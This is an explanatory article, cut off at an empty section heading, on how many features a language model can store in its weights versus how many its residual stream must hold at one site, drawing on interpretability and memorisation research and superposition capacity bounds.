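# How many features a language model knows, and how many its residual stream must carry at once

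## Two different counts of a language model's features

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this well, it has to respond to a very large number of different things, such as names, places, dates, grammatical forms, programming languages and famous quotations. The vector that holds its intermediate results at any one point is small by comparison, with hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

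Researchers who study the internals of language models deal with two counts. The first is the number of properties, or *features*, that a model can represent across all texts. The second is the number that its residual stream must hold at one point in one text. The first can be very large while the second stays modest, and a limit on one is not automatically a limit on the other.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

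Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's *width*. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part, processes each position separately.

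Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each reads the vector and adds its own output, so that the vector at one position after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is what attention adds and m(ℓ) is what the MLP adds. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. What a layer has written stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the prediction.

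A *site* is one layer at one token position on one input. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence gives it 480 sites, each with its own vector.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents: that the text is in French, say, or that a city should come next. The usual assumption about the form this takes is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Each feature has a direction in the *d*-dimensional space, and the vector at a site is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's value:

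h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Some of the oldest evidence that features lie along directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument from the architecture. A neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and one weighted sum is enough to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Such a weighted sum, an inner product v·h with a vector v that is the same for every input, is called a *linear readout*.

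Only *d* directions can be at right angles to one another in *d* dimensions. Directions that are *nearly* at right angles are far more plentiful, since their number can grow exponentially with *d*. The *superposition hypothesis* is that trained networks use them to represent more features than they have dimensions. The cost is *interference*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a linear readout into its parts, which for feature 1 are

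v₁·h = (v₁·w₁)f₁ + (v₁·w₂)f₂ + (v₁·w₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the signal. Every other term is error from a feature whose direction overlaps with the readout, and it vanishes when that feature's value is zero. (Readers who look up the survey will find that *d* there is the number of features and *m* the width.)

Three features can fit into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, as long as only one is active at a time. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −½ each. Setting negative results to zero, as many networks do, then recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, leaving the same zero vector as when none is active.

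Interference also occurs in trained transformers. In the one-layer model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 4,096 vocabulary tokens share a residual stream of width 256. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection can only make predictions worse, and fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions explains it much better than any pattern in the text could.

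### From the stock to the load

Four counts are in play, from the widest to the narrowest.

| Name | Symbol | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | *N* | All the features the model can represent or recall on some input, at any layer |
| Layer dictionary | *M* | The features that can appear in the residual stream at one given layer, on some input |
| Active features | *k* | The features with a non-zero value at one site |
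| Simultaneous load | (none) | The active features at one site that some later component still has to read |

No row's count can exceed the count in the row above it. A feature active at a site in layer 12 is by definition in layer 12's dictionary, and every feature in a layer's dictionary is also in the stock. *M* is in the middle because it counts the features at one layer across all inputs. These *M* directions must share the *d* dimensions at that layer, but only *k* of them are added together at once. In the example with three arrows, *M* is always 3, and the readout works when *k* = 1 but fails when *k* = 3.

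How far *N* exceeds *M* depends on how many features the layers share. If every feature reaches the residual stream at some layer, *N* is at most the sum of the layers' dictionary sizes. For example, in a hypothetical model with 30 layers and 100,000 features in each layer's dictionary, *N* would be 3 million if no two layers shared a feature and 100,000 if all layers had the same features.

The simultaneous load does not count active features that no later component will read. Suppose that two of the three arrows, features 1 and 2, are active with value 1, and that every component that needs feature 2 has already read it. Then *k* is 2 and the load is 1. Feature 2 still halves the readout of feature 1, to 1 − ½ = ½, because the readout formula sums over every active feature, whether or not a component will read it again.

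A model could limit this damage by removing features it no longer needs. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in 2021. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they may subtract what they detect. A feature's *lifetime* is the number of layers between the one that writes it and the last one that uses it. *Talking Heads* gives direct evidence of this writing and reading. It traces a mechanism in two language models in which one layer writes features into a small subspace of the residual stream and later layers read them.

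Researchers can't measure *N*, *M* or *k* directly in a trained model because nobody has a list of its features. Instead, they usually train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction on the list is called a *latent*, and *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. The length of the list stands in for *M* and L0 for *k*, though a latent is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one.

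### The Eiffel Tower, layer by layer

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a capable model continues with "Paris". Given other prompts, the same model can also name the tower's builder, opening year and height, and recall a good deal about Nairobi, sonnets and tax law. All of that counts towards *N*. The second count includes only what the residual stream must carry at one position, in this case the last word, "of". The illustration below is based on experiments with similar prompts, but nobody has produced a full list of the contents for a real model.

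At an early layer, the vector over "of" plausibly holds the word itself, its position, and the fact that "city" comes just before it. It does not hold the tower, which is represented a few positions back, over the last token of its name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that early MLPs add many attributes of a subject to the vector over its last token. They decoded this vector into the 50 vocabulary tokens it favoured most. In the intermediate and upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J, close to half of the 50 were words associated with the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

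Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reached the same position by a different method. They corrupted the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored internal states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and MLPs accounted for most of the effect around that site.

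By the middle layers, the vector over "of" plausibly encodes that the next word should name the city where the thing mentioned earlier stands. Geva and colleagues tested the order in which information reaches the last position by blocking attention from that position, a few layers at a time. Information from the relation words ("is in the city of") arrived before information from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

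At a late layer, attention has used the request to retrieve the matching attribute, and the vector holds "Paris", perhaps with "France" and a weaker "London". The request is no longer needed, so it doesn't count toward the load, but it remains active and still interferes with other features unless some layer has cancelled it.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, studied almost the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B. They edited the model's weights so that it placed the tower in Rome instead of Paris, then compared the active latents before and after. The latents that stopped being active were concentrated at the last position, in layers 15 to 25. This range is approximate because their dictionary fits the edited model poorly. The dictionary scored only 0.49 out of 1 on a measure of how much of the computation runs through latents rather than unexplained error.

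A quicker check would be to decode the vector over "of" at every layer into vocabulary tokens, using a tool called a lens. Many lenses must be fitted on a body of text, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of text matters. On Ministral-3-8B, a lens fitted on English and one fitted on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt at one layer, although the vectors were identical. A reading of "Paris" at some layer is therefore evidence about both the layer and the lens.

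The residual stream at "of" doesn't need to carry the tower's height or opening year. Some of these attributes may well be active at "Tower", where the early MLPs add many attributes and this prompt uses one. Whether they count toward the load there depends on the rest of the text, because a later position may retrieve the height from "Tower" if the next sentence mentions it. Nobody can therefore determine the load from the vector alone. What the model knows about Nairobi and tax law stays in the weights throughout.

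### What counts as one feature

The feature for the population of Nairobi is not active anywhere on this prompt. It adds nothing to *k* and causes no interference, but it still counts toward *N*, and toward *M* at any layer that would carry it on a prompt about Kenya. Facts and features are different units, though. Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as the Eiffel Tower, its location and Paris. Recalling that triple activates a feature like "Paris", and so does recalling where the Louvre is. Many facts can share one feature, so a model could in principle store far more facts than it has features.

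Even the number of facts in a model is unsettled. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This suggests that a fact and its reverse are separate entries.

Composed concepts can add to *k* without adding to *N*. If a model has one direction for "red" and one for "square", a red square is the sum of the two and counts as two features in *k*. Ten colours and ten shapes then need 20 features, against 100 if every pair had its own direction. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues took a similar view of cats and cars, which they regard as features, while "cat+car" seems to them to be a mixture. Sums are not always enough. A red square beside a blue circle gives the same four-term sum as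 a blue square beside a red circle, so a model that must tell the two scenes apart at one site needs something more, perhaps features for the pairs. Red Square in Moscow surely needs its own entry in *N* too, because its meaning is not the sum of "red" and "square".

Some features take up more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to do arithmetic with days. The circle could be counted as seven features (one per day), two (one per coordinate), or one.

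Engels and colleagues call a feature of several dimensions *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. The circle of days did not split either way in their tests, so it counts as one feature that occupies two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is likely to use many latents to cover such a circle, in which case counting latents overestimates the number of features.

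The same concept may also lie along different directions at layers 10 and 20. It then counts once in *N* and once in each layer's *M*, so anyone who trains a separate autoencoder for each layer and adds up the features will count it twice. The cross-layer transcoder that Friedman and Song used removes some of this double counting because each of its latents can write to every later layer. But it also inflates the count in another way, because a single concept often spreads over several latents, which is why changing one latent rarely changes the prediction much.

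*N* therefore depends on what counts as a feature, and the field has no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. It leans towards the third, while acknowledging that this definition is slightly circular. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find over 100 features in seven models. They point out that a classifier for French text may actually have found French nouns. They also saw some features split into finer ones as models grew.

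The choice of unit affects some counts more than others. If "French" is divided into ten mutually exclusive kinds of French text, *N* rises by nine, but a French sentence still activates only one of the ten.

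## Knowledge kept in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers learned during training. They stay the same whatever text the model reads, whereas the model computes its residual stream anew for each text. Most of the weights are in the MLPs. In a standard design, each layer has about 8*d*² weights in its MLP and 4*d*² in attention, so the usual account of factual storage starts with the MLP.

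### How a neuron stores an association

An MLP consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Neuron *i* has a list of *d* input weights kᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a list of *d* output weights vᵢ. The neuron processes the vector x at a site in three steps.

1. It takes the inner product of x with its input weights and adds the bias. The result is large if x contains the pattern that the input weights describe.
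2. It sets a negative result to zero. What remains is the neuron's activation, mᵢ = max(0, x·kᵢ + bᵢ).
3. It multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

The whole MLP therefore adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, usually plus a constant vector. Researchers call kᵢ a *key* and vᵢ the *value* stored under it, by analogy with a lookup table.

Once attention has brought the previous word to the position of "Tower", the vector there might hold two features with value 1, "this word is Tower" and "the previous word is Eiffel", along directions at right angles. A neuron could have the sum of those two directions as its key and a bias of −1. On "Eiffel Tower" its activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and it adds its value vector, which might point partly towards "Paris" and partly towards "iron". On "the Tower of London" only the first feature is present, so its activation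 is 1 − 1 = 0 and it adds nothing.

That zero is why a stored fact takes up no room in the stream until its key appears. A silent neuron contributes its value vector times zero, and a million silent neurons contribute a million zero vectors. (GPT-2 and many later models use a smoother function than the one in step 2, so a neuron without a match may still add a little.)

A fact doesn't need a neuron of its own, either. The alternative is to treat the activations of all the neurons in the layer, taken together, as the key. The output weights then form one matrix W, and a single matrix can hold many pairs at once. To store the values u₁, u₂, … under the activation patterns a₁, a₂, …, set

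W = u₁a₁ᵀ + u₂a₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a₁ gives u₁(a₁·a₁) + u₂(a₂·a₁) + …. If the patterns have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, the result is u₁ plus a small error. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses a matrix of this kind to predict which tokens are likely to follow each token.

### Looking for facts in trained models

Early experiments on whether trained MLPs work like this used models that are small by today's standards. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model of width 1,024 trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer and 65,536 in all. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

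The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns were about wording, and from layer 10 more of them were about topic.

The values were harder to interpret. The team converted each value vector into scores for vocabulary tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the neuron. The tokens matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance. They almost never matched in the lower ten layers, possibly because the outputs of those layers are in a form that can't be decoded into the output vocabulary.

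A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. Describing a layer as a lookup table with one answer per key is therefore too simple. The students also saw only the strongest activations, so the experiment doesn't show what a neuron contributes when it fires weakly.

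Meng and colleagues studied where a model stores specific facts. In their restoration experiment on 1,000 factual statements, restoring an MLP's output at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the lost probability, while restoring attention's output there recovered 1.6. When they held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring a vector in the lowest layers did almost nothing, so those vectors matter mainly through their effect on later MLPs.

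To test the idea further, they wrote new facts into a model with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the output matrix of one middle-layer MLP as the matrix W above. The key is the activation pattern at the end of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random openings. An optimiser finds a value vector that makes the model give the new answer, and a small correction to W then ties the value to the key while disturbing other pairs as little as possible.

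On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. This kind of edit changes the values of existing weights without adding parameters or dimensions.

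Geva and colleagues (2023) separated the stages of recall by switching off ten consecutive MLPs at the subject's last token and counting how many of the 50 tokens decoded from a later layer were still associated with the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that number by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

Attention, more than MLPs, picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of queries, the top token of at least one attention update to the last position was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Before attention picked it out, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector.

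### Facts outside the MLPs

The same 2023 experiments gave a first reason to doubt that MLPs hold all the facts. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of at least one attention head linked a token of the subject's name to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links held hundreds of them.

Later work has made it even less certain where models store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on attention and MLP modules in several model families. The early MLPs again played a key role in the GPT-based models, but factual associations were more concentrated in attention in the Qwen-based models, which have a newer design.

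The restoration method is also too sensitive to wording for a method meant to locate a stored fact. When Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-2 XL in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, using three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it identified layer 16 for the first, layer 12 for the second and layer 20 for the third.

They also compared a learned fact with one inserted by ROME. Given "Elon Musk was born in", the original model first ranked a token related to South Africa among its top ten at layer 39. After an edit to make the answer Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. These are case studies of a handful of prompts, but they suggest that the model does not recall an edited fact in the same way as a learned one. Other researchers, whom Geva and colleagues cite, had already changed facts by editing layers that localisation methods had not picked out.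 ROME's success is good evidence that an MLP can hold a fact, but weaker evidence that training put the fact there.

Language models can store facts in their attention weights as well as in their MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed every MLP from GPT-2-style models and found that, with enough training, these models stored about as much per parameter as models with MLPs. With a tenth of that training, removing the MLPs lowered storage per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, so MLPs seem to make facts quicker to learn.

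The key-value reading of MLPs has held up better as a description of what individual neurons do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that people can make sense of an MLP's own neurons nearly as well as the latents of a separately trained autoencoder. Whether MLP or attention weights hold the facts makes little difference to how many features the model knows or how many its residual stream must carry at once. Neither kind of weight takes up space in the residual stream, and an attention head writes a fact there only when the input calls for it.

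### Bits per parameter

Researchers use bits to measure how much knowledge the weights can hold, because some facts contain more information than others, as a passport number does compared with a yes-or-no answer. Specifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each a random name, date and city of birth, university, subject of study and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information. They turned these records into short biographies with varied wording and trained models from scratch on up to 20 million people. They then used each model's prediction errors to calculate how much of the random information it had learned.

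Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held from 1 million to 500 million parameters and for any combination of width and depth with at least two layers. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each didn't change how much the models stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also answer questions about the people in the training data, so they had not simply memorised sentences.

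Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on data with no structure. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation by how much shorter the strings' description became when the trained model was available. As the dataset grew, the total bits memorised rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took that plateau as the model's capacity. It averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6.

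The two figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things and trained their models for different amounts of time. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of every string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, leaving out any capacity their models used to learn English sentence patterns. One model in the 2025 experiments, with 6.86 million parameters, reaches capacity at about 36,000 random strings. If the dataset were exactly that size, the model would see each string more than 50,000 times during training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each invented person 1,000 times. How much each difference contributes is unknown. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a method based on quantisation (rounding the weights), but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from prediction error and tested rounding separately.

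Both figures are for clean, artificial data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites other researchers' estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters trained for 100 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li expect 7 billion parameters to be enough to store the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. But in their own experiments, when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two.

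### A growing store at a fixed width

The width of the residual stream affects these limits only because a wider model has more parameters. A short proof establishes this for a simplified network without normalisation or rounding.

One construction divides the *d* dimensions of the stream into two groups, one for a name and one for an answer. It represents *n* names by different vectors x₁, …, xₙ of length 1. The largest inner product between any two of them, *c*, is less than 1 because the vectors differ. Each name has a neuron with key xᵢ and bias −*c*, whose activation is 1 − *c* on its own name and zero on every other name. The neuron's output weights are yᵢ/(1 − *c*), where yᵢ is the desired answer, so it writes exactly yᵢ for its own name.

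No neuron writes to the dimensions that hold the name, so every layer reads the same name, and the *n* neurons can all be in one layer or spread over many. A network of fixed width *d* can therefore recall all *n* answers for any *n*, using *n*(2*d* + 1) parameters. Three dimensions are enough, two for the name and one for the answer.

A model needs more parameters to store more facts. To recall *n* answers, each picked at random from *T* possibilities, the weights must hold at least *n* log₂ *T* bits, since otherwise there would be more possible sets of answers than settings of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this bound for models that make some errors.

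The construction also wastes many parameters. At width 768 it uses 1,537 parameters for each answer, while the models of Allen-Zhu and Li, at 2 bits per parameter, needed about 24 for all the attributes of one person. Trained models must therefore pack many facts into the same weights, which fits the matrix account of storage better than the idea of one neuron per fact. Morris and colleagues mention several theoretical capacity estimates for particular architectures but add that none yet extends to modern transformers with many layers.

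Their measurements show the same growth in trained models. These are the results at width 256 with 32-bit numbers:

| Layers | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Bits in one residual stream vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 million | 4.15 million | 8,192 |
| 2 | 2.12 million | 8.49 million | 8,192 |
| 4 | 3.70 million | 13.6 million | 8,192 |
| 8 | 6.86 million | 27.1 million | 8,192 |

Going from one layer to eight multiplied the capacity by 6.5, while the vector stayed the same size.

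The gap is much wider at the scale of a usable language model. A model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bits each, holds 16 billion bits. If its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and stores each number in 16 bits, one vector holds at most 65,536 bits, so the weights hold about 244,000 times as much. This ratio understates the gap because it compares the weights' measured capacity with the vector's theoretical maximum. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights' theoretical maximum is 128 billion bits, nearly two million times the vector's.

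This comparison sets the weights against the vector at only one site. A 32-layer model reading about 7,600 tokens has roughly 244,000 sites, so all its vectors together have about as many raw bits as the weights are estimated to store. A bit count also doesn't determine a feature count, so we can't calculate *N* from the 16 billion bits or *k* from the 65,536. The arithmetic does rule out a model that keeps everything it knows in the vector at one site.

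### Adding memory without adding width

Engineers have begun to exploit this separation by adding weights but using only a small fraction of them for each token. A *mixture-of-experts* model, the common example, replaces each MLP with several alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8% of their parameters on any one token. Counting every expert, storage per parameter was lower than in ordinary models by a factor of only 1.3, so most of the unused experts' parameters were still useful for storing facts. *Memory layers* go further. They add a large table of trainable keys and values, and the model selects a few entries for each token.

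Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), uses no learned keys. It is meant to save the several layers an ordinary model uses to identify what a familiar name refers to. In one example, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" still represents only Wales, a country in Europe, at layer 3. A table could supply the meaning of the whole phrase in one step.

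Engram first merges variants of a token, such as upper and lower case. A hash function, which is a fixed formula, then turns the last few tokens into row numbers in several large tables. The rows fetched from these tables form a memory vector. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how the model then projects the fetched vectors back to its own width. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains how the model compares the memory with the current residual stream to compute a gate, a number that scales the memory before it enters the stream. The gate is small when the two don't match, and tends to be larger on names of several tokens and on fixed phrases.

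The version in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters between them. Each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens in tables of about 16 million rows. For each token, it fetches 6,144 numbers, about one in 16 million of the numbers in its tables. The other rows stay in memory, and they needn't be on the graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can fetch the rows from the host computer's memory while the first layer is still running.

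Engram shows that a store can grow by many billions of parameters without a wider residual stream. Those parameters may hold fewer facts than they would at 2 or 3.6 bits each, because those figures come from ordinary transformers, and in a hashed table unrelated phrases sometimes share a row.

### Keys and outputs in a limited space

One possible objection is that the stream does limit how much the weights can store. To recall a million entities, the model must be able to produce a million different keys in the stream and then write the right output for each one, and both the keys and the outputs have to fit in *d* dimensions.

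Outputs are the easier half because many facts share the same one. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in "Paris". Meng and colleagues compiled a set of false facts for their editing tests, with 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects but only 749 different objects, an average of about 29 records per object.

Each entity needs a different key, but telling keys apart takes few dimensions. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to give a million entities different combinations, and thirty are enough for a billion. Names are already combinations of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs. Even if every entity has its own direction, nearly at right angles to all the others, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of entities. Engram computes row numbers directly from the tokens, so the lookup key never passes through the residual stream.

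The objection is right that keys must not be too close together, and real keys must be further apart than the theorem requires. In the proof above, a million names spaced evenly around a circle would be different enough for exact arithmetic, but the inner product of neighbouring names would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1. Sixteen-bit numbers cannot represent a difference that small, and any interference from other features would be far larger.

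## How width limits the features present at once

When a text calls up a stored fact, that fact's feature becomes one of the *k* features active at a site. The largest *k* that still allows correct readings depends mostly on the width and only weakly on *M*, the size of the layer's dictionary.

### Room for many directions

Coin tosses can produce a large set of nearly perpendicular directions. If a coin toss sets each of a direction's *d* coordinates to either +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, the direction has length 1. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of *d* terms, each +1/*d* or −1/*d*. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about 1/√*d*, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, at a width of 4,096. Llama 3 8B has this width, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses it as an example of superposition because the model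 must compute scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary tokens from those 4,096 dimensions.

Some pairs will overlap more than is typical. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits how often this happens. The inner product of any one pair exceeds a limit μ, in either direction, with probability at most 2e^(−*d*μ²/2). Since *M* directions form fewer than *M*²/2 pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is less than *M*²e^(−*d*μ²/2). As long as this number is no more than 1, some set of *M* directions has no pair over the limit. *M* can therefore be as large as

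M = e^(dμ²/4).

Setting μ to 0.1 keeps every pair of directions between 84 and 96 degrees apart. The formula then guarantees about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and about 780 million at width 8,192, because doubling the width squares the number. Setting μ to 0.2 allows angles between 78 and 102 degrees, and the formula then guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at width 4,096.

Arranging the directions more cleverly would not reduce their average overlap by much. Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of vectors of length 1. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies that the average squared overlap must be at least 99.6% of the value for random directions.

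### Why silent features cause no error

A packing count measures how many directions fit, but not how many of them a model can add together and still read. If a later component reads each feature by taking an inner product with that feature's direction, the error comes only from the other active features.

If ten features are active, an inactive feature's reading contains ten error terms, whether the dictionary has a thousand entries or a billion. Enlarging the dictionary adds more readings that could be wrong, but it adds no error to the existing ones.

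In the simplest case, feature directions are random and every active feature has the value 1. An inactive feature should read 0, but each of the *k* active features adds an error of about 1/√*d* to its reading, with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, like steps in a random walk, so their sum has a standard deviation of about √(*k*/*d*).

With *M* features to read, a few readings will be unlucky. The largest of *M* draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln *M*) standard deviations above the average, so the largest false reading is about

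√(2k ln M / d).

An active feature reads about 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the active features from the silent ones as long as the largest false reading stays below it. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and solving for *k* gives *k* ≈ *d*/(8 ln *M*), with these results:

| Features in the layer's dictionary (*M*) | *k* at width 768 | *k* at width 4,096 | *k* at width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
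| 100,000 | 8 | 44 | 178 |
| 1 million | 7 | 37 | 148 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 25 | 99 |
| 1 trillion | 3 | 19 | 74 |

Going from a million features to a billion costs a third of *k*, while quadrupling the width quadruples it.

Accuracy declines gradually around these values. At width 4,096 with a million features, the chance that some inactive feature reads above 0.5 is about one in 13,000 when 25 features are active and about 7% when 37 are. With 74 active, about 100 inactive features would read above 0.5 at a typical site, although nearly all of the active ones would still read correctly.

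The formula assumes random directions, so it is far too pessimistic for a small dictionary. A layer of width 4,096 with at most 4,096 features could give each feature a perpendicular direction, and all of them could be active at once without interference.

### One combination or every combination

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved a version of this estimate with explicit constants. The theorem, published in September, concerns one set of at most *k* active features, fixed without regard to the directions, with values between −1 and 1. The directions are independent and uniformly random. Without noise, if

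d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every reading, of active and silent features alike, is within ε of the true value. At width 4,096, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem allows 26 active features from a million and 19 from a billion. These figures are lower than 37 and 25 mainly because they hold the chance of any error to 1%.

The theorem's probability is over random dictionaries, but a trained model has only one. Averaging over dictionaries gives a result for a single dictionary. If every combination fails in at most 1% of dictionaries, then for any mix of inputs, some single dictionary fails on at most 1% of those inputs.

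Vompa also simulated the idealised case with 2 to 24 active features, dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features, and widths of 64 to 512. Each setting had 40,000 trials. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached the bell-curve prediction. The directions were synthetic, and the paper calls the connection to how language models work speculative.

A dictionary that works on 99% of inputs may still fail badly on the rest. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set a stricter requirement. One fixed set of linear readouts must recover every feature to within ε on every combination of at most *k* active features, again with values between −1 and 1. They proved two bounds, each up to a constant factor that depends on ε:

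- A width of order *k*² ln *M* is enough.
- A width of order (*k*²/ln *k*) ln(*M*/*k*) is necessary, provided that ε is greater than √(5*k*³/*M*).

With a million features and a tolerance of 0.49, the condition on the lower bound holds for *k* up to 36. The two bounds nearly match. Exponentially many features can still share a layer under this requirement, but doubling *k* takes nearly four times the width.

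Researchers already knew of this difference between the width needed for one combination and for all of them from hyperdimensional computing, a family of methods that store a set of items as the sum of their random vectors. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) showed that a width of order *k*² ln *M* is enough to decode every set of *k* items correctly, and that order *k* ln *M* is enough for any one set with high probability. Vompa's newer theorem extends this to features of unequal strength, and Garg and colleagues supplied the lower bound for all linear readouts.

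### How the proofs work

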